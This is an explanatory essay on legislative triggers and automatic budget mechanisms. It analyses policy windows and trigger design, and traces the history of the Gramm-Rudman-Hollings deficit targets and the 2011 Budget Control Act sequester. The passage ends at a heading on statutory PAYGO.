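# Conditional legislation and automatic triggers as substitutes for political will after a crisis

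## What a legislative trigger is and what it changes

Conditional legislation is law whose effect depends on a later event. A legislature passes a rule that names a condition and fixes what will happen if it is met. Such a rule is usually called a trigger. Governments have attached triggers to budget deficits, public debt, unemployment benefits and abortion law. Stock exchanges halt trading under similar rules, and in the past few years AI companies and legislators have written or proposed triggers for AI. Supporters mostly want triggers to bring action when it is needed, without a new political fight.

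### Policy windows

Many measures cannot pass in ordinary times because opponents can block them or the subject never gets near the top of anyone's agenda. Then a crisis comes, and for some weeks or months the same measures can pass. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon called such a period a policy window. He described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems that might get attention, solutions that specialists develop, and politics, meaning the public mood and who holds office. In a book on the research that grew out of this model, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the window as an often brief chance to join the three streams.

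Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* lists several fairly ordinary reasons why policy windows close: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), following Kingdon, write that most windows close before anyone can use them, since attention often jumps to another problem first. They conclude that specialists may need to have solutions ready before a problem gets attention. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) raises a similar concern, that windows close before there is enough evidence for workable solutions.

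The streams are a metaphor, and nobody can know in advance how long the window after a given crisis will stay open. But if the general picture is right, drafting a bill before a crisis solves only part of the problem, because it still needs a majority afterward. With a trigger, legislators try to use one window to settle what happens in later crises, when there may be no window. The trigger itself still has to pass, which may also require a window.

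### The five parts of a trigger

Suppose that a state depends on one large reservoir, and that after a bad drought its legislature passes a Reservoir Act. Every 1 May, the state's geological survey measures how full the reservoir is. If it is less than 40 percent full, the water commissioner must announce this within ten days, and from 1 June every farm loses a fifth of its irrigation allowance for the season. To cancel the cut in any year, both chambers of the legislature must pass a bill and the governor must sign it.

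The indicator is the quantity or event that decides whether the condition holds, in this case the water level on 1 May. The survey measures it, and the commissioner declares that the condition holds. The action is the one-fifth cut. The fifth part is the override rule, which settles how a later act can cancel, delay or soften one firing of the trigger while the trigger stays in force.

Drafters can get any of these wrong. For instance, an indicator can fluctuate too much. *Mandatory Spending* (2006), a review of budget triggers by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), suggests setting the threshold outside the indicator's normal range. If a program's costs usually land within 5 percent of the estimate, only a gap of more than 5 percent should set off the trigger. Drafters also have to choose between past data and a projection. GAO thought projections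 might suit long commitments such as Social Security, the US public pension. A projection gives earlier warning, but somebody has to choose its assumptions.

The choice of who does the measuring matters. If the Reservoir Act gave that job to the agriculture department, a reading of 40.5 percent would deserve checking. A budget expert interviewed by GAO raised the same concern about spending triggers, saying that drafters should consider who will judge and how neutral that judge is. Giving the measuring and the declaring to different offices partly addresses this concern. Congress did so in the Tariff Act of 1922, which the U.S. Supreme Court examined in *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). A Tariff Commission had to investigate production costs at home and abroad, with public notice and hearings, before the President could proclaim a new rate of duty.

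An escape clause is part of the rule and suspends it in circumstances the drafters specified, whereas an override is a later decision made outside the rule. The Reservoir Act might exempt any year in which the governor has declared a food emergency. GAO thought that budget triggers could well need an escape clause, because nobody can predict what the economy will be like when they fire, but it added that legislators can overuse escape clauses.

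### Hard triggers, soft triggers and standby powers

The Reservoir Act as it stands has a hard trigger, one whose action takes effect without any further decision by the legislature or an official. Nobody has a decision to make after 1 May, because the commissioner has to announce the figure and the cut follows. GAO's examples are automatic tax increases, spending cuts and changes in who qualifies for a benefit, all of which go ahead unless Congress steps in.

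If the act instead required the governor only to send the legislature a plan for saving water when the level fell below 40 percent, it would be a soft trigger, which forces only a report, a proposal or a vote. GAO found a soft trigger in the US law governing Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. If Medicare's trustees determine in two consecutive years that general revenue will exceed 45 percent of the program's spending at some point in a seven-year period, the President must submit a proposal to Congress, but Congress does not have to pass it.

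GAO recommended that Congress consider triggers for mandatory spending, which is set by standing benefit rules instead of annual votes. GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented because the budget resolution for fiscal year 2008 created new points of order, which shows how loosely people use the word "trigger." A point of order is a procedural objection that a member can raise against a bill, in this case one that would increase the net deficit by more than $5 billion in any of four ten-year periods. These points of order restrain new bills but do nothing when an existing program grows, which was the problem GAO had set out to address.

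A third version of the Reservoir Act would provide that below 40 percent the governor *may* cut the irrigation allowance. This gives the governor a standby power, which is authority that the legislature grants in advance and that an official may use or decline to use once the condition holds. GAO has no separate category for this. The closest example it discusses is an option from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. Out of concern that automatic cuts could deepen a recession, the option would let some entity judge each year whether the economy was too weak for them. The research service acknowledged that critics could call such a judgment subjective and expect political pressure to influence it.

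American statutes have long mixed these devices. An act of 1794 let the President lay an embargo on shipping "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require", a standby power with hardly any condition on it. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty, but required the President to suspend free entry of these goods from any exporting country that he found taxed American products unfairly. The U.S. Supreme Court discussed both acts in *Field v. Clark* (1892) and stressed that the 1890 act gave him discretion only over how long the suspension would last.

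Calling the 1890 tariff act a hard trigger is a little generous. Its condition was that the President should "deem" the foreign duties "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", so a President who did not want to act could presumably decline to deem them so. When the indicator is this vague, a hard trigger leaves the person who declares the condition met with much of the freedom of a standby power. A statute that says "shall" is therefore a hard trigger only if its indicator is also difficult for that person to dispute.

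### What happens when nobody agrees

When a legislature cannot agree, a hard trigger makes the action go ahead by default, so its opponents, rather than its supporters, must put together a majority. A soft trigger leaves inaction as the default. In budgeting, according to GAO, the existing path continues after a soft response unless Congress and the President act.

Defaults like this already shape much of public spending. Penner and Steuerle (2016), in *Options to Restore More Discretion to the Federal Budget*, point out that US entitlement programs such as Social Security continue without a new vote, while Congress must review discretionary programs every year. The programs that continue automatically have dominated spending growth for decades, and cuts have fallen mostly on the others. By their account, existing commitments had used up all federal revenue by 2009, before the new Congress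 arrived. They acknowledge that this is partly due to an aging population and rising health costs, so the growth doesn't show the effect of the default alone.

A toy calculation isolates the effect better. Three bodies have to agree before the law of the invented state can change: the two chambers and the governor. Suppose that when the reservoir runs low, each of them favors the irrigation cut with probability one half, independently of the others. If there is no trigger, a new law needs all three, and the chance of that is

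1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Once the hard trigger is law, the cut goes ahead unless all three want to cancel it. The chance of that is also 1/8, so the cut happens with probability 7/8, even though everyone's opinions are the same in both cases.

Weaker versions of the act make the cut less likely than that. If the governor holds a standby power, the cut happens whenever the governor favors it, which is half the time. (Ignoring veto overrides by two-thirds votes, the legislature could cancel the cut only with the governor's signature.) With a soft trigger, the probability stays at 1/8 unless the plan that must be made public changes some minds. If the plan raised each body's probability of favoring the cut from 0.5 to 0.6, a new law would pass about 22 percent of the time.

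One half is an optimistic assumption, because farmers vote and a cut in irrigation is unpopular in the summer when it takes effect. If each body favors the action with probability p, a new law passes with probability p³ and the trigger survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. The difference is 3p(1 − p).

| Chance that each body favors the action | New law passes | Trigger survives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
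| 90% | 72.9% | 99.9% | 27 points |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 75 points |
| 20% | 0.8% | 48.8% | 48 points |
| 10% | 0.1% | 27.1% | 27 points |

The expression 3p(1 − p) is also the probability that the three bodies disagree, because a trigger changes the result only when they do. If all three want the action, they will pass it anyway, and if all three dislike it, they will cancel it. At p = 10 percent, the action is 271 times as likely to happen with a trigger as with a new bill, but the trigger still fails nearly three times out of four.

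The other assumption that favors triggers is that the two chambers and the governor decide independently. When one party controls all three, they tend to want the same thing. If they always agreed, and were as likely to favor the cut as to oppose it, a new law would pass half the time and a trigger would survive half the time, so the legislature would gain nothing by enacting the trigger early. Even under divided government, the three may tend to agree if the triggered action hurts constituents in every district at once.

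The calculation also assumes that each side gets only one chance to vote, but a trigger may be law for years before its condition is met. Suppose the three bodies vote on the question once a year, and each time each body again has a one-half chance of supporting the rule. After five years, the rule is in force with probability 62 percent if it started as law and 38 percent if it did not. The advantage of starting as law shrinks over time, though more slowly in an actual legislature, which does not reopen every old law every year.

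GAO reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It wrote that "no process can force agreement where one does not exist", and it expected people to circumvent any trigger whose underlying goal had lost support. Some of the experts it interviewed strongly favored triggers, arguing that a rule that makes legislators revisit rising costs is better than no rule. Others predicted that Congress would ignore or evade them, and one pointed to "accounting tricks" in which Congress had excluded certain costs from a spending limit to avoid the automatic cuts. This kind of override changes what the indicator counts. It still takes legislation, but it may well draw less attention than an open vote to cancel the cuts. These are opinions from interviews and don't show how often triggers had held.

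An override can, however, be a sign that a trigger worked. Penner and Steuerle treat triggers as backup mechanisms, and expect much of their value to come from the pressure they put on Congress to pass something better first. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set deficit targets and backed them with the threat of a sequester, an automatic and largely across-the-board cancellation of federal spending. Such a trigger has arguably done its job if legislators replace the crude cut with a considered one of the same size, but not if they replace it with nothing. Since the trigger doesn't fire in either case, it is hard to tell whether it worked without knowing what the legislature did instead.

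Penner and Steuerle recommend triggers to rein in automatic growth in the federal budget, but their argument also gives a reason for caution. They complain that old laws have already decided too much of the budget, and that "nobody knows the future well enough" to fix spending so far ahead. The same objection applies to a trigger, which may also be an old law by the time it takes effect. The legislators who wrote the Reservoir Act had one drought in mind, but in some later year the level may fall below 40 percent because engineers have drained the reservoir to repair the dam. The farms will still lose their water unless three bodies can agree in time to stop it.

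### Legal footing in the United States

The constitutional objection to such laws is that Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to someone else. The Supreme Court rejected this objection early, in *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States* (1813). A ban on trade with Britain had lapsed, and Congress had provided for its revival if the President proclaimed that France had stopped violating American neutral commerce and Britain did not follow within three months. The Court saw no reason why Congress should not revive a law "either expressly or conditionally". In *Field v. Clark*, it called the President the "mere agent" of the lawmaking department, whose role was to ascertain and declare the event, though two justices dissented on this point. *J.W. Hampton* added that Congress may let an executive decide when a law takes effect if that depends on future conditions,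 and required only an "intelligible principle" to guide the official. The majority still used that test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Standby powers are at greater risk of failing it. According to the Constitution Annotated (2017), the Court struck down a presidential power to ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas in 1935 because the statute required no finding and gave no guidance on when to use the power.

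These cases let Congress write a trigger, but neither they nor an ordinary statute can stop a later legislature from repealing it. On a related, narrower point, the Court held in *Aurora* that although the original trade ban was to continue to a certain time "and no longer", those words could not restrict Congress's power to extend it. An ordinary trigger is therefore protected by the difficulty of getting two chambers and an executive to agree on undoing it. Drafters who want stronger protection have to put the rule somewhere an ordinary majority cannot change it, such as a constitution.

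## The Gramm-Rudman deficit targets, 1985 to 1990

Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act in December 1985, when most members agreed that the federal deficit was too large but could not agree on how to reduce it. The deficit had grown from $128 billion in fiscal 1982 to $212 billion in fiscal 1985, about 5 percent of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011). (A federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.) President Reagan's budget for fiscal 1986 cut domestic programs and increased defense spending. The Democratic House disliked that mix, and the Republican Senate thought the $180 billion deficit that remained was too high. After seven months the two chambers agreed on a plan with a deficit of $171.9 billion, which depended on $55.5 billion of savings they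 had not yet enacted.

That autumn Congress also had to raise the legal limit on federal debt to more than $2 trillion. Such a bill has to pass eventually for the government to keep borrowing to pay its bills, so it is a good place to attach a proposal that might not pass by itself. Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings attached a schedule of falling deficit targets, enforced by automatic cuts. Reagan signed the bill on December 12 "with great reluctance", according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*, because he could not get the higher debt limit without the targets. The debt limit had in effect opened a policy window, which Congress used to commit itself to smaller deficits without choosing which taxes to raise or which programs to cut.

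### The procedure

The act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in fiscal 1991. Each August two offices forecast the deficit for the fiscal year about to begin: the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the President, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress. If they disagreed, they averaged their figures. Schick (1985), in *Explanation of the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985*, gives the timetable for a normal year:

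1. On August 20, OMB and CBO sent their joint report to the Comptroller General, the head of GAO.
2. On August 25, the Comptroller General reported to the President how much to cut from each account.
3. On September 1, the President issued a first sequester order, which had to follow the Comptroller General's figures exactly.
4. During September, Congress could pass savings of its own.
5. On October 1, agencies began to withhold the money.
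6. In early October, the three offices updated their reports for any new laws but kept the economic assumptions from August.
7. On October 15, a final order cancelled the funds permanently.

In most years, a sequester took place only if the deficit forecast was more than $10 billion above the target. It then had to remove the whole excess over the target. With a target of $100 billion, for example, a forecast of $110 billion led to no cut, but a forecast of $111 billion led to a cut of $11 billion.

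Half of the cut came from defense and half from everything else. Within each half, every program without special treatment lost the same percentage. Social Security, interest on the debt, Medicaid, food stamps and veterans' pensions were exempt, and Medicare could lose at most 2 percent (1 percent in the first year). The Senate Budget Committee's *Sequesters* (2011) estimates that about two-thirds of federal spending could not be cut. This made the cuts to the remaining programs much steeper. A program could also lose money twice, because the sequester made no allowance for cuts Congress had already made to it. Some people argued that the supporters of an exempt program had little reason to bargain, since a failure to agree would not hurt them.

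The act had two escape clauses. The limits did not apply in wartime, and Congress could suspend them by a fast-track resolution if OMB or CBO forecast two consecutive quarters of economic contraction, or if the Commerce Department reported two consecutive quarters of growth below 1 percent.

The sponsors meant the sequester mainly as a threat. Gramm later testified that the objective was to "force compromise and action". Richard Kogan, a House staffer who worked on the bill, described the sequester as "designed to be stupid" in KERA News' *The Last Time Congress Built A Doomsday Machine*.

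### Bowsher v. Synar and the 1987 act

The first sequester came within weeks. In January 1986, the Congressional Budget Office and Office of Management and Budget's *Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1986* (1986) put the deficit at $220.5 billion, $48.6 billion over the target. For that year only, the act capped the cut at $11.7 billion, or seven-twelfths of $20 billion, because five months of the fiscal year would be over before the cut took effect. Defense programs lost 4.9 percent and other programs 4.3 percent.

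Saving $11.7 billion within the year meant cancelling about $24.3 billion of budget authority, which is permission to spend that agencies often use over several years. Legislators knew roughly how large this cut would be when they voted for the act, so the cut shows little about whether a trigger can bind a later Congress that dislikes the result.

Representative Mike Synar, who had voted against the act, sued within hours of the signing. A union of federal employees also sued, because the act suspended a cost-of-living increase in its members' benefits. Both objected to the Comptroller General's role, and in July 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld their objection in *Bowsher v. Synar*.

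The majority reasoned that Congress controlled the Comptroller General because it could remove him by joint resolution, on grounds as broad as "inefficiency", even if it never did so. Since Congress may not execute the laws, it could not give that work to an officer under its control. The Court held that writing the deficit report counted as executing a law, because the Comptroller General had to interpret the act, exercise judgment about the forecasts and set figures that the President could not alter. Defenders of the act had called the task mechanical. Two justices dissented, including Justice White, who thought that in practice Congress was unlikely to remove the Comptroller General.

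The House had wanted the Comptroller General to calculate the cuts because it distrusted OMB. The lower court, whose judgment the Supreme Court affirmed, doubted that the automatic cuts would have passed without this protection. It accepted that Congress could delegate the calculation and thought the act gave officials enough guidance. Its only objection was that the Comptroller General answered to Congress.

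The drafters had expected a legal challenge and included a fallback procedure. The forecast would go to a special joint committee, both chambers would vote on the resulting cuts, and the President would have to sign them. The ruling put this procedure into effect, so cuts now required new legislation. Congress re-enacted the 1986 cuts, but for more than a year afterward it could miss a target without any automatic consequence.

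In September 1987, in another debt-limit bill, Congress restored the hard trigger and made the director of OMB responsible for estimating the deficit. This solved the constitutional problem, although the House had originally distrusted OMB. CBO still published its own estimate, but only as advice and as a benchmark for judging OMB's figures. The Comptroller General only checked afterward whether the President's order had complied with the law.

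The 1987 act also raised the targets and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from fiscal 1991 to fiscal 1993. The table below compares both sets of targets with the actual deficits, in billions of dollars. The figures for 1986 to 1989 come from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Budget Deficit Dips to $152 Billion in Fiscal ’89*, and the 1990 figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office.

| Fiscal year | 1985 target | 1987 target | Actual deficit |
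|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221.1 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 149.7 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155.2 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 152.1 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 220 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | targets replaced |
| 1992 | – | 28 | targets replaced |
| 1993 | – | 0 | targets replaced |

The deficit exceeded the target every year, even after Congress doubled the target for 1989 and nearly tripled the one for 1990. The Bipartisan Policy Center counts fiscal 1989 as the one year in which Congress met the target. The forecast deficit did meet it that year, but the actual deficit exceeded it by $16 billion.

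### The sequesters of 1987 and 1989

The trigger fired twice more under the new rules. *Budget Sequesters* (Keith 2004) lists a $20 billion sequester for fiscal 1988 that cut defense by 10.5 percent and other programs by 8.5 percent. It lasted from October 20 to December 22, 1987, when a law carrying out a new budget agreement replaced it.

Two years later, President George H. W. Bush signed the White House's *Final Order Emergency Deficit Control Measures for Fiscal Year 1990* (1989), which imposed the cuts OMB had calculated in its October 16 report. The cuts totaled $16.1 billion, half of it from defense. The rates were 4.3 percent for defense and 5.3 percent for the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Pentagon officials warned that if the cuts lasted, they could mean nearly 200,000 fewer people on active duty.

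By then some people in Washington preferred the sequester to the deficit bill before Congress. The bill offered little more than token savings and added new programs and tax breaks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Become Masters of Illusion When It Comes to Gramm-Rudman Law*. Richard Darman, the director of OMB, said of the automatic cuts, "At least it's real." The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought they would help a President who opposed higher taxes, because he could veto both a tax increase and a repeal of the sequester, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. A hard trigger thus favors whoever minds the automatic action least, and its designers may not know in advance who that will be.

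Later that year, Congress and the President agreed on a law that reduced the sequester to $5.75 billion, and a technical rule on crediting savings lowered it to $4.55 billion. GAO's *Budget Issues* (1991) examined five civilian agencies and found that even the original order had done them little harm, partly because their appropriations had grown. Most agencies had ignored the provisional cuts from October 1 because they expected Congress to undo them.

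Congress overrode both sequesters under the 1987 rules. According to the Senate Budget Committee, one replacement plan saved more than the sequester it replaced, and the other saved less.

### Meeting the targets on paper

Because the indicator was a forecast, a more optimistic forecast could replace a spending cut. Forecasters who assumed faster growth would expect more tax revenue and a smaller deficit, and nobody corrected the sequester later if growth fell short. Mitchell (1990) conceded this in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, although he was defending the law for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He blamed Congress more than the White House for choosing the most optimistic assumptions.

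It is hard to say how much of the error was deliberate, but a trigger tied to a forecast can fail badly even when the forecasters are honest. The $16.1 billion sequester implies that OMB expected a deficit of about $116 billion for fiscal 1990, because the cut had to cover everything above $100 billion. The actual deficit was $220 billion. The Congressional Budget Office, which had less reason to favor the administration, was still forecasting only $138 billion in early 1990. The government was also paying for the collapse of many savings and loan associations, mortgage lenders whose deposits it insured, and this probably explains a good part of the surprise.

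Asset sales were easier to recognize as a gimmick. When the government sells loans, it gets cash now but gives up later repayments, so this year's deficit falls and later deficits rise. After *Bowsher*, Congress promised to bring the fiscal 1987 deficit down to $154 billion, the most that the target and margin allowed. It got there on paper by selling so many loans and other assets that one senator called the bill a "giant garage sale", as the Los Angeles Times' *Balanced Budget Proves Elusive* reported. Many analysts expected the real deficit to be about $180 billion, but it was $149.7 billion, partly because of the sales.

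The third method was to move payments from one fiscal year to another. In 1986 Congress made a $680 million payment to local governments five days early, which put it in a year whose deficit no longer mattered for the test. In 1989 the Pentagon moved a payday from October 1, the first day of fiscal 1990, to September 29, the last workday of fiscal 1989. The government also paid farmers their crop supports early. Together these changes took $4 billion off the 1990 deficit and added the same amount to 1989, which had passed its final test in October 1988.

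The effect is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose that the old year's deficit will be $148 billion and that OMB forecasts $112 billion for the new year. The target is $100 billion, so the forecast is $2 billion beyond the margin and the sequester has to cut $12 billion. Now suppose that officials move $4 billion of pay into September (all amounts in billions of dollars):

| Payday | Old year's deficit | New year's forecast | Sequester | Two-year deficit after any sequester |
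|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1 | 148 | 112 | 12 | 248 |
| September 29 | 152 | 108 | none | 260 |

Moving the $4 billion payday two days earlier, into the old fiscal year, saves the government nothing, because employees receive the same pay. But it brings the new year's forecast deficit within the margin, which avoids $12 billion of cuts. The old year's deficit is then larger than forecast, though the act had no penalty for that. Officials can repeat the move the following September, which gives the new year back a payday that was not in its forecast on the day of the test. If they do this every year, every forecast will be $4 billion below the deficit that follows, even if the forecasters make no mistakes.

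Congress had tried to stop such maneuvers with the 1987 act, which barred OMB and CBO from counting most asset sales and, with certain exceptions, savings from transfers between adjacent years. The payday still moved in 1989. Budget Counsel's *Shifts From One Year to Another* (2017) reprints a Washington Post editorial that mocked this "floating payday" as an attempt to cut the deficit "without cutting the budget".

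The savings and loan bailout used the same loophole for much larger sums. In August 1989, ten months into the fiscal year, Congress arranged to charge $20 billion of the cost to fiscal 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Bailout of S&Ls Seen Crippling Curbs on Deficit* quoted a budget analyst who said this had never happened "on so massive a scale". Another $30 billion went through a new agency whose borrowing did not count toward the deficit. Because that agency would pass borrowed money to the Treasury, the bailout was expected to reduce the official 1990 deficit by about $13 billion.

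In a similar accounting move, Congress took the Postal Service out of the budget, claimed $1.7 billion in savings, and then required the service to pay $400 million to a part of the government still in the budget. Congress could also increase spending after October 15 without causing a second sequester, although this might take 60 votes in the Senate.

OMB could follow the sequester rules while all this went on. GAO's *Deficit Reductions for Fiscal Year 1990* (1989) found that OMB and the President had substantially complied with the act, apart from some immaterial errors. GAO criticized the act itself, which it thought encouraged short-term solutions. An independent body measuring the deficit would have helped with biased forecasts, but it could hardly have stopped Congress from passing a law that changed what there was to measure.

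### Fiscal 1991 and the end of the targets

These methods did not close the gap between the deficit and the targets. From 1987 to 1989 the deficit stayed at around $150 billion, while the revised targets were due to fall by $36 billion a year from 1990. Shifting a payday could hide a few billion dollars, but by the summer of 1990 the gap was far too large to hide that way.

In August the Congressional Budget Office's *Initial Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) forecast a deficit of $165.2 billion against a target of $64 billion. If CBO's figures had been binding, defense programs would have lost 41.8 percent and other programs 38.0 percent. Exemptions explain much of the size of these cuts. Only about $121 billion of the $982 billion in nondefense spending was open to the across-the-board cut. Bush had also exempted military personnel, and without that exemption the defense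 cut would have been about 25 percent. Neither CBO nor OMB had included enough money to finish the savings and loan bailout, and including it would have pushed the deficit above $230 billion.

OMB's final deficit figure in October was $147.3 billion, which required cuts of $41.7 billion in defense (34.7 percent) and $41.7 billion in other programs (31.6 percent). The economy was weakening, but in August it did not yet meet the conditions for the recession clause. The latest two quarters showed growth of 1.7 and 1.2 percent, and CBO forecast no contraction. Because the targets were fixed in dollars, a slowdown too mild to suspend them increased the required cuts.

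Few people could accept cuts of a third, least of all in defense during the Gulf crisis. Congress could have raised the targets again, but the President would have had to sign that bill too. Instead, Bush and congressional leaders negotiated a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion, in talks that included a summit at Andrews Air Force Base. Bush signed it on November 5, 1990. The sequester had set a deadline and a severe penalty for missing it, but both chambers and the President still had to agree on the actual tax increases and spending cuts.

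One part of the new law, the Budget Enforcement Act, in practice replaced the fixed deficit targets with two rules. It capped discretionary spending, and its pay-as-you-go rule required that new tax and benefit laws, taken together, not increase the deficit. The targets formally survived, but they were adjusted for economic changes so that they would not be breached as long as Congress obeyed the other two rules. A sequester now depended on the cost of what Congress enacted, so a recession or a bank failure would no longer set one off. But deficits could also grow under existing law without triggering a sequester.

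A sequester was also smaller and better targeted, because it fell on the category of spending that had broken the rule. Two sequesters followed for fiscal 1991. A drafting error in a foreign aid bill caused the first, a $191 million cut that Congress later cancelled. The other cut domestic programs by $13 for every million dollars and saved $1.4 million.

### Disagreement over the results

Mitchell defended the law by noting that federal spending, adjusted for inflation, had grown by 4 percent a year from 1980 to 1985 and by 1.4 percent a year since. He also pointed out that the 1989 deficit was only $152 billion, compared with the $272 billion CBO had projected in 1985. But his estimate of the 1990 deficit, $123.8 billion, was nearly $100 billion too low.

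Spending growth slowed after the targets began, but the trigger may not have caused most of the slowdown. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis agreed that spending had been restrained since then, but noted that the budget plan Congress adopted in the summer of 1985, before the act, would have reduced projected deficits to a little over $100 billion by 1990 if Congress had followed it. CBO also projected that more than three-quarters of the fall in the fiscal 1987 deficit would come from outside forces such as economic growth and low interest rates.

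Some of the best evidence of restraint concerns a less famous provision, which made it harder to add deficit-increasing amendments to bills on the floor. Many in Congress believed that it had kept the Senate from adding tax breaks to the 1986 tax reform, including one for retirement accounts that would have cost $15 billion over five years. Much like the rules that replaced the targets in 1990, the provision limited new legislation.

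Critics complained that the law gave politicians a way to look responsible. Hollings, one of its three sponsors, said Congress was using it "as a shield to hide behind". Pete Domenici, a Republican senator who supported the law, admitted that trying to meet one year's target sometimes made later years worse. If so, some of the gimmicks did harm as well as hiding the deficit. Gramm replied that the mechanism could not be blamed for who was elected to the Congress that evaded it.

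In October 1990, the Los Angeles Times asked seven analysts whether the law had helped (*Ax Gramm-Rudman-Hollings?*). Kathryn Eickhoff, a former chief economist at OMB, credited the first sequester with $11 billion of true savings and the brief 1989 sequester with some more, but doubted that the law had added anything in other years. Claude Barfield of the American Enterprise Institute thought it had helped bring the two sides together. The economist Lester Thurow thought the negotiators had become serious because Germany and Japan might stop lending so much to the United States.

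Barfield seems closer to the truth about the timing, since the talks took place under the threat of enormous cuts on a known date. The Bipartisan Policy Center goes further and says the 1990 deal helped bring about the balanced budgets of the late 1990s. Some of the law's strongest defenders disliked the deal it had produced. The Heritage Foundation's *The Results Are in on the 1990 Budget Agreement* argued that the new rules permitted more spending and higher deficits than the old targets would have. That comparison assumes Congress would have let cuts of a third take effect, although it had not let even the 5 percent cuts of 1989 stand.

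Few wanted to revive the fixed targets. When President Clinton suggested an enforcement mechanism during later budget talks, John Kasich, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, refused. "We've seen that movie," he said, in the Los Angeles Times' *Balancing Budget*. "We don't want to see the sequel." Congress did, however, turn to the threat of a sequester again in 2011.

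## US budget and Medicare triggers that Congress suspended or repealed

Congress had to raise the debt limit again in August 2011, and House Republicans refused to do so without a plan to shrink the deficit. The resulting Budget Control Act let President Obama raise the limit by up to $2.4 trillion. It capped discretionary spending for ten years, which was estimated to save $917 billion, and set up a joint committee of twelve legislators, half from each party, to find at least $1.5 trillion more. If Congress did not enact a committee bill by January 15, 2012 that saved more than $1.2 trillion, automatic cuts would start a year later.

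Other triggers in those years applied to new tax and benefit laws and to Medicare, and Congress stopped nearly all of them from taking effect. The 2011 sequester did take effect, and part of it is still in force.

### Why the 2011 penalty took effect

The committee produced no bill, so the cuts had to supply the whole $1.2 trillion over nine years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026) gives the arithmetic. OMB first took off 18 percent, or $216 billion, because smaller deficits would also save interest. It then divided the rest evenly:

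($1,200 billion − $216 billion) ÷ 9 = $109.3 billion a year.

As in 1985, defense bore half of that, Social Security and Medicaid were exempt, and Medicare could lose at most 2 percent.

The indicator was whether a law existed by the deadline, which was much harder to game than a deficit forecast because moving a payday could not change it. Mike Solon, a longtime adviser to Senator Gramm, told NPR that the "lifeboats" legislators had used in the 1980s "were either burned or holes were drilled in the bottom of them".

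Legislators still expected to avoid the cuts, as Congress had largely done in 1987 and 1989. OMB's report on the first year called the sequester "a blunt and indiscriminate instrument" that nobody had intended to use. In theory, neither party would tolerate the cuts, Republicans because of defense and Democrats because of domestic programs. But Republicans on the committee would not accept the tax increases Democrats wanted, and Democrats would not cut Medicare and Social Security without them. The committee gave up in November 2011. In early January 2013, Congress postponed the cuts by two months and took $24 billion off the first year, which left about $85 billion. Obama signed the order imposing the cuts on March 1, 2013.

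Both parties disliked the sequester, but a penalty forces a compromise only if both sides like it less than the compromise on offer. Obama wanted to replace the sequester with a mix of taxes and spending cuts, while House Republicans wanted to replace it with other spending cuts. Many of them had also come to see it as the largest cut they were likely to get from a Democratic president. Each party could therefore prefer the sequester to the other's replacement, and the House, the Senate and the President could not agree to cancel it.

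### Furloughs, caps and the cuts that stayed

Congress reversed the cuts to air travel most quickly. On April 21, the Federal Aviation Administration began putting its staff, including air traffic controllers, on unpaid leave one day every two weeks to save money. Delays spread through the major airports. By the end of that week, the Senate had passed a bill without a recorded vote and the House had approved it 361 to 41. The bill let the agency move up to $253 million from airport construction grants to its operating budget, and controllers returned to full schedules that weekend.

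This override moved part of the sequester from travelers to construction projects without changing its total size. Other groups waited longer for relief. About 57,000 children lost places in Head Start, the preschool program for poor families, and Congress did not restore the program's money until the following January. Congress probably acted faster for delayed passengers because they were numerous, often well-off and easy to film, and because its members fly home most weekends. It also helped that the agency had spare money available.

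After the first year, the automatic cuts reduced discretionary spending by lowering its annual caps. Congress raised the lowered caps in two-year deals reached in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. David Ditch, a budget analyst at the Cato Institute, points out in *The Lame-Duck Choice* (2026) that the two deals of President Trump's first term raised the caps for both defense and domestic programs. Such deals were possible because each party could get more money for the programs it cared about. The caps expired after fiscal 2021.

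The cuts to mandatory programs have run every year since 2013. Congress set them to end in 2021 but has extended them ten times, and they now continue through fiscal 2032, with a few more months for Medicare. Around three-quarters of mandatory spending is exempt. The Congressional Research Service gives OMB's estimates of the cuts in the first year and in fiscal 2027, in billions of dollars:

| Category | 2013 | 2027 |
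|---|---|---|
| Defense | 0.05 | 2.93 |
| Medicare and certain other health programs | 11.37 | 27.37 |
| Other programs | 5.38 | 7.93 |

Most of the money comes from the 2 percent cut in Medicare payments to hospitals, doctors and insurers. Patients keep the same benefits and receive no notice of the cut. Congress suspended the cut during the COVID-19 pandemic and later phased it back in.

### Statutory PAYGO

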